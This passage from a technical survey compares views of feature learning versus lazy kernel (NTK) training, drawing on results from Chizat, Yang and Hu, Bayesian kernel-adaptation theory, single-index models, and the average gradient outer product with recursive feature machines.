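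Two familiar choices, the scale of the initial weights and how the output is scaled with width, affect κ even when no one sets α directly. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying all initial weights by λ has the same effect as multiplying the output scale by λ^q. For a two-layer network of width n, with a multiplier m in front of the sum over hidden units, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a quantity of order 1/√n + 1/(nm). With m = 1/√n, the NTK scaling, both terms vanish as the width grows. With m = 1/n, the mean-field scaling, the second term stays at 1. Yang and Hu reach the same division between the two scalings by measuring activations.

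### What happened when Chizat and colleagues made networks lazy

In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 50 hidden units to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units, using 1,000 examples with 100 dimensions each. The test error rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the error of the linearized model. They also reported the lowest test error reached at any time in training, so poor regularization doesn't explain the result. When they varied the width n instead, networks with the multiplier 1/√n generalized poorly as n grew, while the error of those with 1/n stayed near zero.

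They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network for images, on CIFAR-10 with output scales from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped sharply as the scale grew, then leveled off. To check that the network was becoming linear, they measured the share of ReLU units that were on for the same images before and after training. A share near 100% indicates that the network has stayed close to its linearization.

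They also widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet, another standard image network, sevenfold. They compared ordinary training with training at a scale of 10 million, where the on–off patterns did not change.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
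| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Features designed in advance | not given | 82.3% |

The last two rows show linear methods from earlier work. These methods learn no representation, yet they beat the lazy networks by more than 20 points, so a fixed representation can't fully explain the lazy networks' poor scores.

The training accuracies suggest that a failure of optimization also explains some of the gap in test accuracy. A linear model with far more parameters than examples should be able to fit every example, and these models didn't come close. Chizat and colleagues trace this to the NTK's eigenvalues, which set how fast each pattern of errors shrinks. The largest 0.2% are about ten times the size of the next ones, and the rest get steadily smaller, so most patterns had barely begun to shrink when training stopped. They also cite a linearized convolutional network, designed to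 avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%.

Xu and Ziyin found smaller gaps with two-layer ReLU networks on the same images. They moved two common initialization schemes between the regimes by changing the output scale and learning rate. Moving the Kaiming scheme into the feature-learning regime raised test accuracy by about 5 points, and moving the Xavier scheme into the kernel regime lowered it by about 10.

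These experiments support Chizat and colleagues' claim that networks that perform well in practice are far from the lazy limit. They are weaker evidence about how well a kernel could perform.

### Linear networks that are only partly lazy

The formula for the two-weight network, K = √(c⁴ + 4f²), contains one term from the initial weight and one from what the network has learned. Xu and Ziyin find the same structure in a two-layer linear network of any width, which they solve exactly for data along a single direction. In their solution, the square of the learning speed is the sum of a term that grows with the target and a term fixed by the initial weights and the inputs. Training is in the kernel regime when the second term dominates.

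Xu and Ziyin identify three ways for a network to leave the linear regime. The weights of the two layers can become more aligned, become less aligned, or change in overall size. All three change the NTK, but they doubt that the third has anything to do with learning actual features.

The two-weight network supports their doubt. In the bottom row of its table, the NTK grew 200-fold, yet the network can represent only multiples of x both before and after. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes how fast a kernel method learns, but not the function it converges to from a zero start. Defining feature learning as a change in the NTK is therefore too broad, unless the definition excludes this kind of rescaling.

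Tu and colleagues study a linear network with many inputs and outputs. The network computes Ax, where A = W₂W₁ is the product of two weight matrices. Any matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by certain factors, called its singular values, and training has to bring those of A to the right sizes. If all weights start as random draws with variance σ² and the width is n, the learning speed along a direction with singular value s is approximately

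2η√(s² + (σ²n)²).

This has the same form as the formula for the two-weight network, with σ²n as a threshold. When s is far below σ²n, the speed is constant and the direction trains as it would in a linear model. When s is far above σ²n, the speed is proportional to s, so a direction that has grown large trains faster. Tu and colleagues call such a direction *active*.

With 1,000 inputs and outputs, a width of 100,000 and σ² = 0.001, the threshold is 100. The singular values start at around 10, where the speed is only 0.5% above its minimum. If the target requires a singular value of 1,000 in some direction, the speed there ends up ten times as high. The hidden layer changes too. The vectors through which the two weight matrices handle that direction go from nearly perpendicular while it is lazy (a cosine of 0.1 at s = 10) to almost parallel once it is active (0.995 at s = 1,000).

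Both kinds of training can therefore happen at once in the same network. Tu and colleagues show the benefit by training a network on a noisy version of a target matrix that has only a few nonzero singular values. If all directions stay lazy, the network fits the noise along with the target, and its error on the true matrix never approaches zero. With a lower threshold, the few large directions cross it and converge while the network has hardly learned the noise. In an experiment with five such directions, the test error was lowest in the short period after those five had converged and before the rest did. The gain depends on stopping then, since the network later fits the noise as well.

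A short initial period of lazy training is also useful because it aligns a linear network's singular directions with the target before active training begins. A linear network that starts out active can get stuck if these directions are misaligned.

Whether a network is lazy also depends on its task, because it becomes active only if the target's largest singular value exceeds σ²n. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with entries of about 1 has a largest singular value near 1,000 if it has very low rank, but only about 63 if its entries are independent random numbers. The example network, whose threshold is 100, would become active on the first target and stay mostly lazy on the second. For the low-rank task, Tu and colleagues calculate that fully lazy training requires a width greater than the square of the input dimension, which is a million units here. They suggest this may be why researchers rarely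 see fully lazy training in practice.

The result weakens the idea that "lazy" describes a whole network, although Tu and colleagues point out that it shows only mixtures of two kinds of training, not a third kind. They leave open whether nonlinear networks mix the two in the same way.

### Where the two views disagree

Under Yang and Hu's assumptions, a network meets the activation criterion exactly when it departs from a kernel. Outside those assumptions, it can do either without the other.

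The linear network with only its first layer trained, described earlier, has moving activations and a constant NTK. Yang and Hu give a second case, in which only a middle layer trains, and it shows more clearly what such a network gains. Let

f(x) = vWUx / √n,

where U and v stay fixed and W trains. The output is linear in W, so training follows the linearization exactly and the NTK stays at its initial value, which is x·x′ for large n. Now take one step with learning rate 1 on an input x₀, and let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Each of the last hidden activations moves by an amount of order 1. Working out the feature kernel in the limit of large width gives

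F(x, x′) = x·x′ + χ²(x₀·x)(x₀·x′),

where the second term is new. Two inputs that both resemble x₀ now have more similar activations than before.

The activation criterion counts this as feature learning, but the linearization view doesn't. The activation criterion suits an engineer who wants to replace the last layer and fit a new one, because training has changed the kernel the new layer would use and so left something to reuse. The linearization view suits someone who wants to know whether the network learned a function that a fixed kernel could not have learned, which it didn't in this case.

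The opposite disagreement arises when an important change is confined to a few units. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK parametrization has 10,000 units and inputs of length one. One unit has a last-layer weight of 100, and the other weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. That unit contributes about 1 to K(x, x) when it is active, and the others together contribute about 1. Its input weights receive a gradient 100 times the usual size, so one step can switch it off for x and cut K(x, x) from about 2 to about 1. The linear approximation has then failed, yet the root-mean-square change in the hidden layer is only about 0.01, and the feature kernel barely changes.

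Random initialization would almost never produce such a unit, so the example doesn't contradict Yang and Hu's theorem. But it shows that an average over units can miss a change that dominates training.

### Do features evolve in the lazy regime?

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* disputes the word "lazy" and argues that the last hidden layer evolves even under NTK scaling. It uses the ordinary feature map, the last hidden activations h_t(x) after t steps. To measure change, it takes the length of the whole difference, ‖h_t(x) − h₀(x)‖, and the inner product h_t(x)·h_t(x′), and divides neither by any power of the width. Its main proposition is that, when the loss is the distance between outputs and targets, this inner product varies during training, and that it does so with probability 1 in the limit of infinite width. The proof writes h_t as h₀ plus the accumulated change and expands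 the product. One resulting term, the inner product of the changes at x and x′, almost surely does not vanish.

This is compatible with the usual account. In the earlier one-step example, each of 10,000 activations shifts by about 0.01, so the whole change has length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. At width one million, each shifts by 0.001 and the length is again 1, so the change does not vanish as the network widens. But the activation vector of a ReLU network grows from a length of about 70 to about 700, so the relative change falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. The undivided inner product also changes by about 1, while its size grows from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Yang and Hu warn readers not to confuse their per-coordinate sizes with the ordinary length of a vector.

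The proof also mixes the two measures. The initial inner product is written as a covariance, which is an average over units, but the remaining terms are sums over units. If every term is an average, the change disappears in the limit. The proposition therefore changes the meaning of "evolving features" and does not refute the usual claim.

The undivided measure does capture a real effect, because this small collective shift is what changes the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* is right that "lazy" is a poor word for a layer that does this. But Jacot and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had already described the effect, and a new last layer gains little from it. To move the output by 1, the new layer would need a weight vector of length about 1 if it used only the learned shift, but only about 1/70 if it used the random activations present from the start. Gradient descent from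 zero tends toward the smaller weights, so the new layer mostly makes little use of what the earlier training added.

A remark after the proof covers a different case, where the last hidden layer keeps a finite width while the other layers become infinitely wide. The activations in that layer then do move, and with 100 units each shifts by about 0.1 however wide the other layers are. But the feature kernel is part of the NTK, so the NTK moves too, and the network is no longer lazy in the strict sense.

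The experiment offered in support is hard to interpret. It trained ReLU networks on part of the text8 corpus at two widths.

| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the last hidden layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Length divided by the square root of the width | 0.049 | 0.061 |

The last row follows from the first. In the lazy regime, the length should stay about the same as the width grows, and the per-unit change should fall, here from 0.049 to about 0.028. Both rose instead. The largest change in a single unit also rose, although the argument assumes that such changes vanish. Two widths can't establish a trend, but these networks may not have been in the lazy regime.

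*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* also offers an explanation for the score of zero that Yang and Hu reported for the NTK limit on word analogies. Each word was a separate input coordinate, so with a single hidden layer the initial activations for different words were unrelated. With ReLU units and a second hidden layer, they would be correlated from the start, but equally for every pair of words, because all the input vectors are equally far apart. By the formula the paper uses, the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first ReLU layer. "Queen" would be no closer to "king" than to any other word, so a kernel frozen at these values would still do no better than chance.

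## The view that internal kernels must adapt to the data

Under both views so far, a kernel can change without any change in which inputs are similar under it, as when the NTK of the two-weight network grew 200-fold. A third view, which comes mostly from statistical physics, concerns how the kernel changes. It defines feature learning as the difference between the average feature kernel of random networks and that of networks that have fitted the data.

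### The kernel before and after the data

Take the earlier two-layer network in the NTK parametrization,

f(x) = v·h(x) / √n,

and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. This distribution over networks is the *prior*. Now suppose that each training label equals the network's output plus random noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule makes networks whose outputs lie near the labels more probable than the others, and the new distribution is the *posterior*. It also describes a kind of training. As Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023), in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*, explain, gradient descent with weight decay and added noise draws networks from the posterior if it runs until its statistics settle.

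The prior kernel F₀(x, x′) is the average of φ(u·x)φ(u·x′) over random weights u. It depends on the architecture but not on the labels. Researchers call it the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The posterior kernel F is the average of the feature kernel over the posterior. On P training examples, both kernels are P × P matrices.

At infinite width in this scaling, F equals F₀, so the average prediction is that of kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty on large weights. Its outputs on the training inputs are F₀(F₀ + σ²I)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels, I the identity matrix and σ² the size of the penalty, or ridge. Accordingly, Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, find representation learning in Bayesian inference at finite width but not at infinite width.

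### A correction of order one over the width

A linear network that fits its labels without noise shows how large the finite-width effect is. Hold v fixed and split each activation vector into its component along v and its n − 1 perpendicular components. The output depends only on the first, so fitting the label y_μ forces that component to equal √n·y_μ/‖v‖. The other n − 1 keep their prior distribution. Averaging the inner products gives

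F = F₀ + (1/n)(yyᵀ/q − F₀), with q = ‖v‖²/n.

The number q is a measure of the squared length of the last layer relative to its prior average, and it barely varies in a wide network. The table yyᵀ contains the products of pairs of labels. With labels of ±1, it makes two inputs more similar if they share a class and less similar if they don't. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula as an approximation for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

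They tested it by training tanh networks on random inputs with labels of 0 and 1, using as many examples as hidden units. The product of two labels is zero unless both are 1, so only pairs of examples from class 1 should shift on average. Those pairs did shift, by an amount inversely proportional to the width. The networks were trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that does not sample from the posterior, so the result isn't limited to the Bayesian setting.

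Whether this change is small depends on whether one looks at single entries of F or at its eigenvalue along the label vector y. Suppose n = P = 1,000, the labels are ±1, q = 1 and F₀ is the identity, so that different inputs start out unrelated. Each off-diagonal entry moves by only 0.001, but the entries in each row move in a pattern that matches the labels, so the eigenvalue along y rises from 1 to about 2. If the classes had been well separated from the start, with an eigenvalue of 1,000 along y, the same correction would raise it by only 0.1 percent. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* gives a similar result for deeper networks with several outputs, where the kernel is a prior kernel plus a term of order 1/n confined to the directions of the labels.

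### An effect of order one in mean-field scaling

The correction stops depending on width if the output is scaled down. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, use f(x) = v·h(x)/(γ₀n), so a large γ₀ means a small output and rich training. They let the width go to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed. For a linear network with one hidden layer and unit weight decay, their equations reduce to

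F⁻¹ = F₀⁻¹ − γ₀²aaᵀ, with a = (F + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The vector a is the training error y − f̄ divided by σ², where f̄ is the average output. The equations are self-consistent, meaning that F and a depend on each other. The inverse kernel sets how improbable each pattern of activations is, so subtracting aaᵀ makes the pattern that would reduce the error more probable. As F grows in that direction, the error shrinks and the growth stops. As γ₀ goes to zero, F approaches F₀. Seroussi and colleagues' equation for ordinary scaling has the same form, with 1/n in place of γ₀² and a small extra term.

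Suppose again that F₀ is the identity, and let y have length one and the noise go to zero. The eigenvalue c of F along y then satisfies

c = 1 + γ₀²/c,

and all other eigenvalues stay at 1. The solution is 1.01 for γ₀ = 0.1, 1.62 for γ₀ = 1 and 10.5 for γ₀ = 10, whatever the width. Depth compounds the effect. With three hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, each layer multiplies the eigenvalue by 1.38, which gives 1.38, 1.91 and 2.63. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) also finds that shrinking only the output strengthens the adaptation in every layer.

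Nonlinear networks need a numerical solution. Lauditi and colleagues compared their solution with a two-layer network of width 5,000 trained to tell airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The adaptive kernels matched the trained network and had a lower test loss than the fixed kernels, except for a range of small training set sizes where the richer network overfitted. In a five-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images, raising γ₀ aligned the kernels with the labels, starting with the last layer.

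In these limits the trained network is again a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the labels and can't be written down before training, so the network isn't lazy. This result holds only with noise or weight decay. Without either, the final predictor depends on the path training took, and regression with the final kernel doesn't reproduce that predictor.

### Why small corrections can grow with the data

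In ordinary scaling it is tempting to treat 1/n as small and keep only the first correction. Seroussi and colleagues show why this fails with many examples. The relative change in the kernel is governed by

χ = aᵀF₀a / n,

and the numerator generally grows with the number of examples, so χ can be 1 or more in a network thousands of units wide.

Their clearest case is a two-layer convolutional network with 1,600 examples. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of its input, and its width is the number of filters, C. If one computes χ from the infinitely wide network's error, the variance of the filter weights along the target's direction is multiplied by 1/(1 − 633/C). This factor is about 94 at 640 filters but negative at 320, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. The self-consistent equations avoid this problem because in them the error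 falls as the variance grows, and they agreed with the trained networks at both widths.

In fully connected networks with ordinary scaling, by contrast, χ reaches 1 only at widths of a few units, according to Seroussi and colleagues, so they scaled the output down to see an effect. In three-layer networks trained to imitate a teacher, the variance of the first-layer weights along the teacher's direction was then two to three times its infinite-width value. In every other direction, the variance stayed at its infinite-width value.

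Adaptation can also be sudden. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Goring, Nam and colleagues (2025) derive a theory of two-layer networks that reduces to kernel ridge regression at infinite width but has a phase transition at finite width.

### When the kernel is only multiplied by a number

A dispute arises when the width and the number of examples grow together. Aiudi and colleagues find that, in ordinary scaling, a fully connected network with one hidden layer makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process with kernel qF₀, where F₀ is the prior kernel and q is a single factor that depends on the data.

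In a linear network the reason is simple. For a fixed last layer v, random first-layer weights make the output a random function with covariance exactly qF₀. The data can therefore affect the distribution of outputs only by making some lengths of v more probable than others. Without noise, Aiudi and colleagues' equations for q reduce to

q² − (1 − α)q − αs = 0,

where α = P/n and s = yᵀF₀⁻¹y/P. The number s is 1 if the labels are as large as the prior expects, and then q = 1. If the labels are twice as large, s is 4. The factor q is then 2 with as many examples as hidden units, and 1.03 with a hundred times fewer.

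This is consistent with the label term in F because the two results describe different kernels. F is the average of the table that the hidden layer produces, while qF₀ is the kernel that gives the right predictions when inserted in the regression formula. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that the two are not equivalent, because the predictions also involve inverses of the hidden kernels and the posterior distribution of the last layer. In the case with 1,000 examples and 1,000 units, s and q are both 1, so the prediction kernel hasn't changed, although F has doubled along the labels. Someone would therefore report feature learning after measuring the hidden layer, but not after looking only at the predictions.

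### Does rescaling count?

Ridge regression with two eigenvalues illustrates the effect a common factor can have. The fitted outputs reproduce a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The table uses σ² = 1.

| Kernel | Eigenvalues | Share fitted, first direction | Share fitted, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10 and 1 | 91% | 50% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 100 and 10 | 99% | 91% |
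| Second direction amplified | 10 and 100 | 91% | 99% |

Multiplying the kernel by 10 has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge by 10. Both changes fit every direction more closely, but no rescaling can make the second direction fit better than the first. If the first direction contains mostly noise and the second contains the signal, only the kernel in the last row helps.

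Without a ridge, predictions depend only on the kernel's shape, not its overall scale. Suppose two features have prior variances 10 and 1, and the only training example has both features equal to 1 and a label of 1. For a new input whose first feature is 0 and second is 1, the prediction is 1/(10 + 1) = 0.09. Multiplying both variances by the same positive number doesn't change this prediction, but increasing only the second variance to 100 raises it to 100/110 = 0.91.

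Aiudi and colleagues conclude that a finite fully connected network of this kind can't beat the best-tuned fixed kernel. The factor q always appears together with the prior variance of the last layer, so tuning that variance in an infinitely wide network could produce the same predictions. They restrict the claim to Bayesian training in ordinary scaling and allow that other effects may appear when the number of examples approaches the number of parameters.

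On this evidence, rescaling alone shouldn't count as feature learning. The factor depends on the labels only through the single number s. Two tasks that sort the same images into different classes can have the same s, and they would then produce the same kernel, which couldn't reflect which images each task groups together.

### Where the kernel changes shape

Convolutional networks escape the single factor even in ordinary scaling. In Aiudi and colleagues' model, each image is divided into patches, and F₀ⁱʲ compares patch i of one image with patch j of another. The prior kernel adds up only the comparisons at matching positions, F₀ⁱⁱ. After training, the prediction kernel is proportional to

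Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼF₀ⁱʲ,

with a whole matrix of factors learned from the data. Two images can become similar because related patterns appear in different places. If the filters are local but not shared between positions, the network learns one factor per patch and never compares different positions. Aiudi and colleagues don't count this as the same mechanism, although unequal factors would still change the kernel's shape.

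They compared the architectures on 500 grayscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. The fully connected network's test loss fell steadily as its width grew, so the infinitely wide network was best. The convolutional networks did best with around 50 filters, and adding more worsened their performance towards the infinite-width level. This fits the theory, although the setting was chosen to make the effect visible.

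For fully connected networks, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *From Kernels to Features*, trace much of the disagreement to the choice of summary variable. Theories that summarize the network by the length of its last layer can only find a factor. Theories that keep one variable per training example can find a change of shape. In a linear network both give the same average output, even in mean-field scaling, and the self-consistent equation shows why. The average output on the training inputs is Fa, and multiplying the equation by F₀ on the left and Fa on the right gives

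Fa = (1 + γ₀²aᵀFa)F₀a.

The kernel has changed shape, but the prediction applies it only to the vector a, where the change amounts to multiplication by a number.

The two kinds of theory make different predictions about how much the outputs vary between trained networks. Rubin and colleagues trained linear networks of width 200 on 80 examples from a linear teacher. As they moved towards mean-field scaling, the outputs varied more along the teacher's pattern than along that of an unrelated teacher. The adaptive theory predicted this and the rescaling theory did not. But for a linear network, this is weak evidence against rescaling. q is slightly uncertain under the posterior, and a change in q moves all the fitted outputs together along one pattern. A rescaling theory leaves out this variation because it replaces q with its most probable value.

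Nonlinear networks provide the stronger evidence, because their average prediction differs too. Rubin and colleagues trained a nonlinear student on a nonlinear teacher. The prior kernel and its rescaled version both predicted that the student would miss the nonlinear part of the target, but the student learned it, as the adaptive theory had predicted. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike has to spread its examples over a huge number of candidate functions, such as the 22,100 different cubic terms in 50 input dimensions. Once the kernel has amplified the teacher's direction, the network can learn nonlinear functions of that direction from far fewer examples. Rescaling the whole kernel can't do this, because it amplifies every direction equally.

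## The view that features must capture the structure of the task

A kernel can adapt to the direction a target depends on, to noise in the labels, or to a pattern that merely correlates with the labels. None of the three views so far distinguishes these cases. On a fourth view, a network has learned features only if the change inside it reflects what the target depends on.

Researchers usually study this with *multi-index functions*, which have many inputs but depend on them only through a few directions. They have the form f*(x) = g(Ax), where A has d columns, one per input, and only a few rows. For example, a function of 1,000 inputs might equal (x₁ + x₂)², which depends only on the sum of the first two. If there is only one direction, a unit vector w*, the function is g(w*·x) and is called a *single-index function*. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart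 and Cartis, 2025) equivalently describes multi-index functions as those whose gradient with respect to the input always lies in the same low-dimensional subspace. Learning features then means finding that subspace.

### One large gradient step

A single gradient step can be enough to find a single direction. Ba and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *High-dimensional asymptotics of feature learning*, and Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi studied similar targets in the same year. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, build on this work. They use the two-layer network

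f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

with Gaussian inputs. Each wⱼ starts with a length of about 1 and each aⱼ with a size of about 1/√n, so the initial output is close to zero. One step with learning rate η on P examples moves wⱼ by about

Δwⱼ ≈ (ηaⱼ/√n) · (1/P) Σᵢ yᵢσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

Because wⱼ is random, the factor σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) has almost nothing to do with the label yᵢ, and its average c can replace it (c is 1/2 for the ReLU). The step is then

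Δwⱼ ≈ (cηaⱼ/√n) s, with s = (1/P) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Each unit moves a different amount along the same vector s, so the update to the weight matrix has rank one. For Gaussian inputs, the average of s is w* multiplied by the average slope of g, so s points in the target direction apart from sampling noise. If the labels have variance 1 and the average slope is 0.7, the cosine between s and w* is about 0.57 with as many examples as input dimensions, 0.91 with ten times as many and 0.99 with a hundred times as many. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.01 with w*.

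The learning rate determines how much this matters. If the width and the number of inputs are both 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, each wⱼ starts with a component of about 0.01 in any given direction.

| Learning rate | Typical shift of wⱼ along w* | Variance of the weights along w*, relative to other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 101 |

Lobo and colleagues prove that the feature kernel after such a step is close to

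k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x′), with Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ,

where k₀ is the initial kernel, A is close to 1 and B is of order η²/d. The new kernel is the old one applied to inputs that have first been stretched along w*. For a ReLU network, the linear function w*·x gains an eigenvalue of B/(4d), while linear functions of the perpendicular directions gain nothing. Since all of these eigenvalues start at 1/(4d), the last column of the table also gives the advantage of the target's linear function over the others. The leading eigenfunction changes shape too. At first it depends only on the length of x, and after the step it also contains a small multiple of (w*·x)².

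With a learning rate of 1,000, a typical hidden activation changes by only about a tenth of its size. If η grows as d^(3/4), that fraction shrinks towards zero as the network and its input grow together, while the advantage of the target direction grows as √d. Yang and Hu's theorem assumes a fixed input dimension, so it doesn't cover this case. But the example shows that a small average change can matter a great deal if it is all in the target direction.

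Lobo and colleagues also compared kernels with a trained network of width 400 on a single-index target with 300 inputs. As the number of examples grew, the network's test error approached that of the stretched kernel. The stretched kernel had an advantage because its formula contains w*, whereas the network had to learn w* from the data.

The argument fails when the average slope of g is zero. For the target (x₁ + x₂)², positive and negative slopes cancel, and s contains only noise. A network can still find the direction by a slower route, which Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analyze for networks with very small initial weights. Once the part due to s is out of the way, the weights grow exponentially along the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

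C = (1/P) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the labels have mean zero. For (x₁ + x₂)² minus its mean, the average of C is 4w*w*ᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is the right direction. In their idealized account of a deep network, each layer repeats this with the previous layer's activations in place of x. A pattern that is complicated in terms of the original inputs can then be simple in terms of the features an earlier layer has found.

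### The average gradient outer product

For most data nobody knows w*, but a trained network's own gradients show which inputs its predictions depend on. The *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP, of a predictor f is the d × d matrix

AGOP = (1/P) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the input, not the parameters. For any direction z of length one, zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared slope of f along z. If f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² and the inputs are standard normal, the AGOP has the entry 8 in each of the four positions that involve x₁ and x₂, and zeros elsewhere. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the direction in which x₁ and x₂ rise together.

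Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, connect this matrix to the weights. If W is a layer's weight matrix, the Gram matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. They propose that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ AGOP,

with the gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024, and researchers now usually allow a power of the AGOP on the right-hand side. They call the relation the *neural feature ansatz*. On this account, a layer learns features by amplifying the directions that most affect the output.

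For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was at least 0.97. On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation in networks with five hidden layers was above 0.85. For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights before computing the Gram matrix.

The AGOP describes what the network depends on, which may not be what a person would call the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, with a test accuracy of about 91%. Both matrices put most weight on the eyes. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points when the researchers replaced everyone's lips with one person's, but by 27 points when they replaced the eyes. Presumably people who wear lipstick often also wear eye make-up. The network had learned a real regularity in its data,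 but people may disagree about whether that regularity is part of "the structure of the task".

### A kernel machine that learns features

Any predictor with a gradient has an AGOP, so the procedure does not require a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' *recursive feature machine* uses the kernel

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))),

where γ is a positive constant and the matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. The algorithm begins with M equal to the identity and fits the data by kernel regression. It then computes the AGOP of the fitted predictor, puts it in place of M and fits again. If the AGOP is 100 times larger for one input than for another, a difference in the first input counts ten times as much in the next round.

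In one test of the method, a small star in the corner of each image indicated whether the image showed a truck or an airplane. The first round fitted the training images perfectly but classified only 55.8% of the test images correctly. After several rounds, M was concentrated on the star and test accuracy reached 100%.

On the 121 tabular tasks, the gains were smaller.

| Method | Average accuracy |
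|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Same kernel with M fixed | 83.76% |
| NTK regression | 82.70% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The recursive feature machine beat the neural network by 6 points, but the fixed kernel alone beat it by more than 4, and learning the matrix M added 1.6. Still, the method is awkward for anyone who defines feature learning by hidden activations, because it has no hidden activations. It learns features only in the sense that it learns to weight input directions by how much they matter.

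### Where the relation fails

The power in the ansatz depends on the network. Tansley and colleagues prove that in a linear network with L layers

WᵀW = AGOP^(1/L)

for the first layer, provided that neighbouring layers start out balanced, which means that WₗWₗᵀ equals Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. With one unit per layer and every weight equal to w, this is easy to check. The slope of the network is w^L, so its AGOP is w^(2L), and the L-th root of that is w². With unbalanced starting weights, the relation still holds in the end if training includes weight decay.

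Nonlinear networks can violate it for every power. Tansley and colleagues' counterexample is the target max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), which two ReLU units represent exactly, one for each input. The Gram matrix is then the identity. If the inputs fall equally often in each quadrant, each slope is 1 half of the time and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the AGOP is

¼ × [2 1; 1 2].

No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Adding a third unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but the Gram matrix becomes [2 1; 1 2] and the relation holds exactly. So whether the ansatz holds can depend on a unit that contributes nothing to the output.

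The same example is a reason for caution about high correlations. The exact relation fails, yet the cosine similarity between the identity and that AGOP is 0.89. In a five-layer linear network that Tansley and colleagues trained, the similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000. A theorem by Radhakrishnan and colleagues helps explain such values in untrained networks. If the later layers are random and extremely wide, the AGOP averaged over Gaussian inputs and random output weights is proportional to WᵀW for any first layer, trained or not.

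Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, separate the trivial part of the agreement from the rest. By the chain rule,

AGOP = WᵀGW,

where G is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's result Wx. If G is the identity, the relation holds automatically. They trained a network on x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, a function of five of its many inputs. There G was far from the identity, but the correlation was 0.93. When they replaced G with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues and random eigenvectors, it fell to 0.53. So in this network the agreement depended on a match between W and G that chance would not produce. Gradient descent tends to create such a match, because each update to W is built from the same gradients as G, scaled by the errors on the training examples.

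Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with an identity they can prove. Suppose training with weight decay λ has converged, so that the gradient with respect to W is zero. With hᵢ for the layer's input on example i and δᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to Whᵢ, this means λW = −(1/P) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(λP)) Σᵢ (Wᵀδᵢ)hᵢᵀ,

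where Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the two sides of this identity generally agreed better than the Gram matrix and the AGOP did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct training problems in which the AGOP is nearly uncorrelated with the Gram matrix while the identity still holds. A recursive feature machine built on the identity scored 85.22% on the tabular tasks, against 85.10% for the AGOP version in the same comparison, so the AGOP has no special role in that success.

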